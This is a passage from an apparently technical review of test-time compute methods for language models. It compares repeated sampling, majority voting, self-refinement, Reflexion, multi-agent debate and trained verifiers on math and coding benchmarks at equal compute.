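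| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 80 | 76% | 78% | 92% |

Voting added 18 points on MATH-500 and 10 on GSM8K with the smaller model, using only more samples. Voting accuracy on MATH-500 was near 45% by about 64 samples and changed little after that. The samples for a problem were spread over a median of only about 13 effective answers, which helps explain why the most common answer emerged so soon.

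The voting averages that Bay and Yearick measured level off and do not visibly fall. An average can stay flat while accuracy drops on problems whose most common answer is wrong, if it improves on others. Taking too many votes on these benchmarks wasted computation but reduced average accuracy little or not at all.

### Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026

The Llama models in these experiments predate reasoning models. Hariri and colleagues tested 20 configurations of openly available reasoning models on problems from four recent contests, including AIME 2024 and 2025. Median accuracy was 56.5% with one sample, and median coverage was 82.1% with 80. Repeated sampling still finds many new correct answers when each sample is a long chain of thought.

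Choosing among the samples remained difficult. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the most accurate of the 20 models on a single sample, voting over 80 samples raised accuracy by less than three points. Another method selected the sample whose tokens had the highest average log probability, a common measure of the model's confidence. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% with one sample to 65.8% with 80, even though coverage rose on the same pools. This drop is an example of the over-optimization that theory predicts when samples are selected by a flawed score.

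A second set of 186 contest problems was used to compare levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. Here Qwen3.6 scored each solution without seeing the correct answer, and these scores were used to select a solution.

| Model, 80 samples per problem | Coverage | Accuracy of the selected answer | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 points |
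| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |

Even a perfect selector working on gpt-oss's low-effort samples would have scored below the imperfect selector working on its high-effort samples. Longer reasoning therefore improved results more than selecting among 80 short attempts could. But the high-effort samples also used far more compute. About 16% of them reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while no low-effort sample did. More short attempts might have closed the gap if they had been given the same total compute.

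Hariri and colleagues have released 1,403,520 attempts from their study, so other researchers can apply new selectors to the same pools of attempts without paying to generate them again.

### Right answers by luck or faulty reasoning

In mathematics, a sample usually counts towards coverage if its final answer matches the key. A program that picked one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers at random would solve about 8% of the problems with 80 samples, 63% with 1,000 and practically all of them with 10,000. Language models do not guess every number equally often, and they may find a small, plausible number sooner than a random program would.

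Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 chains of thought, three for each GSM8K problem they looked at. All came from Llama-3-8B samples that reached the expected final answer.

| How often the model solved the problem | Chains read | Valid reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% of samples | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
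| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

More than 90% of the chains were valid, including most of those for the hardest problems, so luck explains little of this model's success on GSM8K. However, the check covers only five problems in the lowest band and none from MATH. When coverage rises between 100 and 10,000 samples, most of the new successes come from problems the model solves less than 1% of the time. Lucky answers could make up a larger share of those successes, but nobody has read enough of those chains to know.

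The three chains in the last column came from a problem whose official answer is wrong. Llama-3-8B gave that answer several times and was marked correct. The larger Llama-3-70B never gave it in 10,000 attempts, which was the better result even though it lowered the model's coverage. This was the only GSM8K problem on which Llama-3-70B had no sample marked correct.

Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH deserves the most suspicion. The model has only 160 million weights and solved fewer than three problems in a thousand on its first try. It solved no problems on CodeContests, which requires an entire working program that would be hard to guess. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia saw too little code in training, but the results would also differ this way if the model were guessing the short answers in MATH. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

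Multiple-choice tests are the extreme case, because coverage on them mostly measures how much a model varies its answers. Higher coverage on such a test does not indicate more knowledge. Hariri and colleagues also drew 80 samples per question on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge that typically offers about ten options. With high effort, gpt-oss-20b had an average accuracy of 45.0% and a coverage of 81.9%. Picking options at random would have given a coverage above 99.9%. The model's coverage was lower because it chose wrong options in all 80 samples on 650 questions.

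### Rare success and impossibility

If none of 80 samples solves a problem, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.7%, since at that rate 80 samples would all fail one time in twenty. For 10,000 failures, the same limit is 0.03%. Llama-3-70B failed every time on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues released. Ten times as many samples might solve many of these or none of them.

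A study can easily miss a rare success if it draws too few samples. Llama-3-70B solved one GSM8K problem 13 times in 10,000 samples. At that rate, a study with 100 samples per problem would have an 88% chance of recording no success, which would make the problem look impossible for the model.

Singh and Singh (2026) ask in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* what a study with n samples per problem can establish about coverage with more than n. The simplest case is n = 1. Suppose a model is right half the time on every problem in one benchmark, while in another it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. One sample per problem gives about 50% on both, however many problems there are, but coverage with two samples is 75% on the first and 50% on the second.

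More generally, let p be the model's success rate on a problem. The number of correct samples out of n determines the averages of p, p², up to pⁿ over the benchmark. Coverage with k samples is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which expands into terms up to pᵏ. When k is larger than n, the data don't directly determine the highest terms. In one of Singh and Singh's constructions, two benchmarks give exactly the same results with 64 samples per problem, but with more samples the failure rate falls as a power law on one and eventually falls exponentially on the other. A good power-law fit up to n samples therefore doesn't prove that the power law continues beyond n.

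They measured the resulting uncertainty on Brown and colleagues' data. For each benchmark, they worked out what a study with 16 or 64 samples per problem could have concluded about coverage with 1,000 samples if it had unlimited problems of the same kind.

| Benchmark and model | Coverage with 1,000 samples | Range consistent with 16 samples | Range consistent with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
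| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to over 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

Going from 16 to 64 samples removes nearly all the uncertainty in these four cases, which is encouraging for forecasts. But real benchmarks have about a hundred problems rather than an unlimited number, and chance differences between such small sets make the ranges much wider. With about as many problems as the MATH set, a deliberately cautious method that guarantees 95% confidence typically gives a range of 58% to 100% for the first row after 16 samples.

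Forecasters narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to the results expected from 64 samples per problem. Its forecast of the failure rate at 1,000 samples was 6% too high on CodeContests, 33% and 43% too high on the two MATH sets, and about 200 times too low on GSM8K. Nearly all of the GSM8K failures come from the single problem with 13 successes. The model solves every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth distribution does not capture one isolated hard problem. Learning about coverage at large k takes more samples per problem, because adding problems to the benchmark does not correct this kind of error.

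### Right once and right every time

The same set of samples can make a model look strong or weak, depending on the measure. In Hariri and colleagues' main set of contest problems, median coverage with 80 samples was 82.1%, but the median share of problems answered correctly in all 80 samples was 15.0%. On SuperGPQA, gpt-oss-20b at high effort got 341 of the 3,600 questions (9.5%) right every time. Requiring 80 correct answers in a row is a severe standard, since a model with a 99% success rate on a question would meet it less than half the time. Still, coverage requires only one correct answer in 80, and few users would accept a tool that succeeds so rarely unless they could easily check its output.

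*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are consistent on easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they were right at least once in every family. When success had to be consistent across repeated tries and variations, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

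Part of this drop is arithmetic. Four independent attempts with a 97% success rate would all succeed only 89% of the time, so a result near 86% doesn't require any special weakness in the models. The comparison between strong and weak models is more informative, because coverage barely distinguishes them even though their reliability differs greatly. Among twelve models that Kelly and colleagues show side by side, the share of families with at least one success ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share with consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

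Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and they favored questions on which a failure would look absurd, so these failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning at inference time helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

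## Equal-cost tests of self-criticism, reflection and debate

Many methods use their extra calls to make the model plan, criticize its own work or argue with copies of itself, rather than to draw fresh samples. The papers that introduced these methods typically reported gains over a single chain of thought. Few of these gains remain when the methods are compared with a vote over independent samples that uses the same amount of compute. Most of the exceptions are due to outside information or badly formatted first answers.

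### What the methods ask of the model

Mirzaei implemented the main methods with short prompts, which make the steps easy to follow.

- Plan-and-Solve tells the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. This takes one call, so it differs from an ordinary chain of thought only in the wording of the prompt.
- Self-Refine starts with an ordinary solution. A second call asks the model to point out errors in it, and a third asks for an improved solution. Mirzaei used three rounds of criticism and rewriting.
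- Reflexion lets the model decide whether to continue. After each attempt, the program asks the model whether its answer is correct and stops if the model says yes. Otherwise, the model writes a short reflection on what might have gone wrong and solves the problem again with its reflections in the prompt. With at most three retries, this takes up to ten calls.
- Multi-agent debate starts with several copies of the model, called agents, that solve the problem separately. In each round, every agent reads the others' solutions and updates its own, and a vote over the last answers decides. Mirzaei used three agents and two rounds.

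The table gives Mirzaei's results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 150 GSM8K problems. The last column gives the accuracy of voting with the same number of generated tokens.

| Method | Calls | Output tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 295 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 1 | 328 | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 1,436 | 83.3% | 88.1% |
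| Reflexion | up to 10 | 712 | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Debate | 9 | 2,681 | 86.7% | 89.0% |

Debate beats chain of thought by 3.4 points but uses nine times as many tokens. Voting with as many tokens as debate beats chain of thought by 5.7 points, so debate's gain is not evidence that the arguing helped.

Later prompts can also contain instructions that the first prompt lacked. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this in a task from the original Self-Refine experiments, where the model had to write sentences containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt did. With these prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered by GPT-3.5 from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly asked for all the concepts, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and revision lowered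 that to 75.1%.

### A shared budget of 20 calls

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison at equal cost in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. They tested Reflexion, Plan-and-Solve, debate, least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into simpler ones, and progressive-hint prompting, which feeds earlier answers back to the model as hints. They took 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, the university-level TheoremQA, the commonsense test CSQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The main models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with three open models as a check. They also tested tree search on Game of 24, where, with GPT-4, it did beat voting.

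Each method could use at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. That allowed a vote over 20 samples, a six-agent debate with 18 calls, or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections in between. Voting regularly beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where all three did about equally well. Also on HotpotQA, a vote over Plan-and-Solve samples beat a vote over ordinary chains of thought. This gain came from a better prompt, and the samples were still independent.

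The first six calls of the debate are six independent samples, so debate and voting start with the same accuracy. After that, debate gained noticeably less accuracy per call. Wang and colleagues found that the variety of GPT-3.5's answers within each round fell from one round to the next. Agents that read each other's solutions begin to agree, so their later answers add less to a vote than fresh samples would, and a shared mistake can spread.

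Reflexion did worst of the three because the model is a poor judge of its own answers. When Wang and colleagues told the program which answers were right, Reflexion beat voting by a large margin. With GPT-4 as the judge, it did only slightly better than with random verdicts. On GSM8K, GPT-4 approved 99.2% of the correct answers but flagged only 15.6% of the wrong ones. Those rates and its overall accuracy as a judge imply that about 66 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, and that GPT-4 would flag ten of them along with seven or eight correct answers. Even if the model then fixed all ten errors without spoiling any correct answers, accuracy would rise by only one percentage point.

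Wang and colleagues also built a strategy that produces several answers per call. It appeared to beat voting at equal numbers of calls, but never at equal numbers of tokens. Their study reports no confidence intervals, and with only 100 questions per dataset, chance could have affected the results considerably. Mirzaei estimates from the spread in his own data that a 95% interval for the difference between two methods would be about ±3 to ±8 points.

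### Matching each method at its own cost

Mirzaei's 2026 experiment addresses this uncertainty using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. It tests every method on the same questions, without providing any information about the correct answers.

Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method generated instead of setting a common cap. For the baseline, he drew 16 samples per question and took votes over many subsets of them to get a curve of voting accuracy against tokens. He then used this curve to find the voting accuracy at each method's token count. He also tested forced Reflexion, which skips the self-assessment and always retries three times, and best-of-8, which draws eight samples and asks the model which is most likely correct.

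The table shows each method's accuracy minus the accuracy of a vote at the same cost, in percentage points. A dagger marks differences that remain significant after a correction for testing several methods in the same setting. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
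| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7† | −5.1 | −3.6† | −6.3† |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0† | −5.3† | −4.2 | −5.5† | −10.1† |
| Best-of-8, model picks | −7.7† | −8.1† | −4.9 | −14.1† | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

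No method is reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and ten comparisons show a method that is reliably worse. After a stricter correction across all 36, only the two largest deficits remain significant. All 22 differences for Self-Refine, forced Reflexion, best-of-8 and debate are negative, but they are not 22 independent results, because methods in the same setting share questions and a baseline. The largest positive difference, 5.7 points for a chain of thought, comes from the decoding method, because it compares one greedy answer with one sampled at temperature 0.7.

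Self-Refine and the chain of thought both use greedy decoding, so they should start from the same answer. After three rounds of criticism and rewriting, Self-Refine has exactly the same accuracy as the chain of thought in five of the six settings and lower accuracy in the sixth. Exact ties would be unlikely if rewriting often changed whether an answer was right, so it probably seldom did. Self-Refine lost to voting in these settings mainly because voting made better use of the tokens. Compared with the chain of thought, forced Reflexion lowered accuracy in five settings and never raised it.

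Reflexion scored well on the smallest model because it was in effect running a low-compute chain of thought. The model declared its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so the program never retried. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. A benchmark score alone would not reveal this, so Mirzaei recommends that tests of such methods report how often the optional steps run.

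The MATH-500 result depends partly on a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off many long solutions. A vote can still produce an answer because some of its samples usually finish, but a method that writes one solution scores nothing if that solution is cut off. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the questions that every method had answered. At 7B, best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, a significant difference, and Self-Refine's deficit was no longer significant. At 3B, Plan-and-Solve's lead grew to a significant 8.5 points. These subsets leave out the longer and harder problems, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

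The experiment covers small models not trained for long reasoning, one configuration of each method, and mathematics problems whose answers a program can tally. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where there is more to critique and answers cannot be put to a vote. Counting input tokens as well widened the deficit of best-of-8 with the 3B model on MATH-500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

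### Judging eight samples or counting them

A vote over the same eight samples that best-of-8 draws provides a test in which only the selector changes.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Difference | Questions on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 30 of 150 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 55 of 150 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 17 of 150 |
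| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 48 of 150 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 8 of 150 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 24 of 150 |

The four differences below 7B are significant, but the two at 7B are not. Position bias is part of the problem, since the smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time.

The gap closes mainly because the larger model agrees with the vote more often. When the two disagreed and exactly one was right, the 7B model was right in 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the vote. These percentages rest on only 11 questions, so they are weak evidence of what a larger model would do. Mirzaei also cites evidence that a model trained as a verifier can beat voting at about the 7B size.

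### Using the correct answer to decide when to stop

In some early reports of successful self-correction, the program had outside information about whether the model's first answer was right. It kept right answers and sent only wrong ones back to the model for revision. Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with up to two rounds of revision, and then let the model decide for itself whether to change its answer.

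| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised only when wrong | Two rounds, no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

In the middle column, accuracy cannot fall because the program lets the model revise only wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy can also rise without any reasoning. CommonSenseQA, which Wang and colleagues call CSQA, has five options per question. A program that guessed among the remaining options after each rejection would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's revisions raised it to 89.7%.

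When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own GSM8K answers without access to the correct ones, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Rewording the feedback prompt affected how much accuracy GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 lost, but no wording produced a gain.

Some newer experiments use the same shortcut. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested agents that run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and look up information. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, Reflexion scored 78.4% and a vote over three runs scored 63.3%. However, as Simhadri acknowledges, Reflexion had up to seven trials and stopped as soon as its answer matched the answer key. FEVER has only three possible labels, so a program that tried each label in turn would score 100% under this rule.

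### Why debate adds little to a vote

Huang and colleagues also compared debate with voting on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using GPT-3.5. Voting over three samples scored 82.5%. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. A second round of debate brought its total to nine responses but did not improve its accuracy, which was 83.0%, while voting over nine samples scored 88.2%.

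*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate among five agents on seven benchmarks. The vote used only the agents' five initial answers to each question, while two rounds of debate in which every agent reads all the others' answers require 15. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

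The Qwen average depends heavily on one simple arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the debate method scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. On Llama, voting still leads by about two points when the arithmetic test is excluded. The results are therefore better evidence that debate wastes calls than that it lowers accuracy. In a smaller check with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate method scored 94.0%.

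A simple model of how agents learn from each other explains why accuracy might not rise. Suppose an agent's belief is a set of counts, with 6 out of 10 for the right answer, and that it gives each answer in proportion to its count. It then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs and adds one count for each. On average three of the five are right, so the new share is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is again 0.6. More generally, if the right answer has a share p of A counts and the agent reads n answers, the expected new share is

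(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In a martingale model of debate, individual debates can move toward the truth or away from it, but the average agent does not improve. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments behind them. An agent that could recognize a sound argument would give right answers more weight, which would raise its accuracy. Choi and colleagues simulated this by fixing the answer of any agent that had answered correctly. Average accuracy on Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires the answer key. They also tried using the majority's answer instead, for example by letting agents that agreed with it keep their answers. This raised debate's accuracy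 to at most 76.3%, still just below the plain vote.

One exception was a team of agents given different roles, including doctor and psychologist, which scored 84.2% on medical questions by debating and 82.4% by voting on its first answers. But on GSM8K, a team with roles such as mathematician and economist scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating.

### When revision repairs more than it breaks

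Suppose a share a of first answers is right, and revision fixes a share r of the wrong answers but breaks a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)r − ab.

If 90% of the first answers are right, revision improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones. This required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy. To be worthwhile, revision must also improve accuracy more than using the same compute for extra votes would.

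*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revises each solution only until it stops changing. The program draws four solutions and asks the model to correct each one, or copy it exactly if nothing is wrong. Revision uses greedy decoding and the same prompt every time, so once the model reproduces a solution word for word, further revision cannot change it. The program then keeps that answer as a vote and replaces the solution with a fresh sample. When the budget runs out, the program votes over all the final answers.

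With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and equal computation, the method matched voting on MATH-500 and two contest sets but scored up to 7.3 points lower on two harder sets. On LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, it scored lower than voting with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points. Most of the benefit came from the fresh samples, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points on the mathematics benchmarks, while revising the original four solutions added at most 2.5.

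The method's main advantage is speed. On part of MATH-500, it matched voting's accuracy in a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting. The program can check many tokens of copied text at once, while voting in this test required drawing many of its samples one after another. When Bilal and colleagues gave both methods the same waiting time, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation.

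Across models and benchmarks, the new method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points where revision repaired more answers than it damaged, by a margin of more than 0.25% of revisions. Where revision damaged more answers than it repaired, voting won by an average of 8.7 points. The largest gains, 7.0 to 14.5 points with one Gemma model, came mostly from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Revision raised the share of that model's samples that gave the final answer in the required format from about 40% to nearly 100%.

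A similar effect may explain the strongest result in favor of revision without outside feedback. In Simhadri's GSM8K test, a single pass by the agent scored 75.7%. One further call, which reviewed the agent's work without seeing the correct answers, raised this to 85.9%, using 4,752 tokens in total. A vote over three passes scored 79.2% and used 11,434 tokens. But 75.7% is surprisingly low for Gemini 2.5 Flash, given that Mirzaei's 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 88.7% with a plain chain of thought. The agent's harness, which requires a fixed cycle of thoughts and actions, was probably losing answers that the reviewer could recover from the notes.

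### Feedback from running code

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not always do better by repairing programs than by writing the same number of new ones, especially when that number was small. This was true even though a failed test can give a model new information.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the value of feedback from the value of another attempt. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short Python programs for 378 tasks. After a failure, the model could retry up to eight times, using one of four versions of the retry prompt. Test results determined when to stop under all four, so each used some outside information. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

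| What the retry prompt adds | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Repair with test output seems to raise that by 12.2 points, while starting again from the original prompt raises it by 18.3. Test output did not help measurably more than a bare notice of failure at any model size. Verma attributes repair's smaller gain to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh.

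Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is nearly right, which fits the tie at 7B. Across six configurations from two model families, the penalty shrank steadily as first-attempt accuracy rose. Larger models might therefore gain from repair, and Arimbur (2026) reports in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* that they do. Arimbur tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to four repairs on two sets of short Python tasks. Repair raised the share of solved tasks by 4.9 to 30.0 percentage points over a single attempt, and in a comparison of token use, its advantage over resampling grew with the model's ability. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of wrong results from programs that ran. The error messages came from the same tests that scored the programs, so a user without such tests could not expect the same gains.

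Training may also teach a model to use feedback better. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a reward scheme for a model that repairs software with up to five rounds of test feedback. A repair that passes all the tests earns 1.5 points on the first attempt and 1.0 after revision, so delaying a correct repair does not increase the reward. An equal-budget comparison in *Dr. Boot* (2025) gives only weak support for such training. On simple Python tasks, models trained to repair programs rarely beat the same models drawing twice as many samples. On APPS, a harder set, repair came close to the doubled sampling and sometimes beat it, but only in models whose first attempts were weak.

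## Experiments on choosing among samples

Selectors applied to the same pool of samples have the same coverage, but they can differ greatly in how much computation they use. Some use more than it took to draw the samples.

### Plain votes and confidence-weighted votes

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting over chains of thought. The usual method at the time was to decode a single chain greedily. Voting over sampled chains improved on this for all four language models and on every task. The vote used no outside information, but it took more computation than the baseline, which generated only one chain.

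A plain vote gives every sample the same weight, even though the model's token probabilities may indicate that some are more reliable than others. Using these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model already produces them. The DeepConf method, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), uses them to weight each sample's vote by its confidence, and it can first discard all but the most confident samples. According to *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), DeepConf defines confidence at each position as the negative average log probability of the n most likely tokens. This value is high when one token dominates, because the alternatives then have very low probabilities. With n = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give 1.10. A sample's confidence is the average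 over its tokens, or in some versions only over its final part or its least confident stretches.

With 512 samples per question, keeping only the most confident 10% raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.3% to 87.4% and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 85.3% to 90.8%. The filtered and unfiltered results came from the same samples, and neither required extra model calls. But each contest has only 30 problems, so a gain of five points is about a problem and a half. Filtering sometimes lowered accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B, which was overconfident on problems it got wrong.

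Other experiments found smaller benefits. In *PETS*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) weighted votes by the model's confidence in the final part of each sample, without filtering, for five reasoning models on five benchmarks. With equal numbers of samples, weighting raised accuracy in about half of the 25 model-benchmark combinations and lowered it in the rest, for an average change of about 0.1 points. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested DeepConf on agents that operate websites. With ten candidates, the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for a plain vote. The larger gains may therefore depend on strict filtering of a very large pool. Confidence weighting also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

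### Trained verifiers that score each solution

A trained verifier adds outside information because it has learned from solutions labelled as right or wrong. Venktesh and colleagues distinguish discriminative verifiers, which output only a score, from generative ones, which write a critique or judgment. A discriminative verifier takes much less compute because it reads each solution once and generates no text.

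Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion weights. They collected ten models' solutions to mathematics problems with known answers and kept the problems that some models solved and others did not. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.

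They tried three ways of using the scores. Take the five samples of the age problem from the first section, which ended in 14, 20, 14, 17 and 26. Suppose the verifier gives both solutions ending in 14 a score of 0.8, the one ending in 20 a score of 0.9, and the others much less. Best-of-N returns 20. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns 14, by 1.6 to 0.9. The third rule, pessimistic verification, gives each answer the value

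average score − α ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the size of the pool and n is the number of samples with that answer. The penalty is larger for answers with little support. With α = 0.5, the setting that Montgomery and colleagues chose, 14 gets 0.53 and 20 gets 0.50.

The table shows accuracy with 32 samples per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

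| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The scores alone did worse than a plain vote on all three mathematics sets, but combining them with vote counts beat the plain vote on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Scoring the 32 solutions took only 2% as much computation as generating them, which is less than one more sample would need. The two methods therefore used nearly the same amount of computation, and the gain probably came from the labelled training data.

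Each gain is small. On AIME 2025, 2.5 points is less than one problem, and Montgomery and colleagues' margins of error cover the random draw of samples but not the choice of problems. The two combined methods also stayed ahead of the plain vote on AIME with solvers of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which is better evidence for the gains. Best-of-N fell further behind as the pool grew, which is consistent with larger pools containing more wrong solutions with very high scores.

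### A verifier that reads the whole pool

Montgomery and colleagues' verifier scores each solution separately, and a fixed formula then combines the scores with the votes. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier to learn this combination. It receives the model's hidden states (the internal numbers the model computes as it writes) for the answers in all the samples, along with the share of samples that agree with each answer. The verifier is a single layer of the kind that language models have dozens of, and they trained it on 64 samples for each of 224 problems.

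Kim and colleagues applied several selection methods to the same 64 samples per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. AMC 12 is the contest from which students qualify for AIME.

| Selector | MATH | AMC 12 | AIME, 1983–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 67.6% | 39.7% | 27.5% |
| Plain vote | 73.2% | 44.0% | 35.9% |
| Small network reading one sample's hidden state | 74.3% | 52.7% | 49.0% |
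| Step-by-step verifier with 7 billion weights | 73.9% | 55.2% | 46.9% |
| New verifier, trained on one sample at a time | 72.5% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| New verifier, reading all 64 samples | 76.1% | 58.7% | 51.0% |

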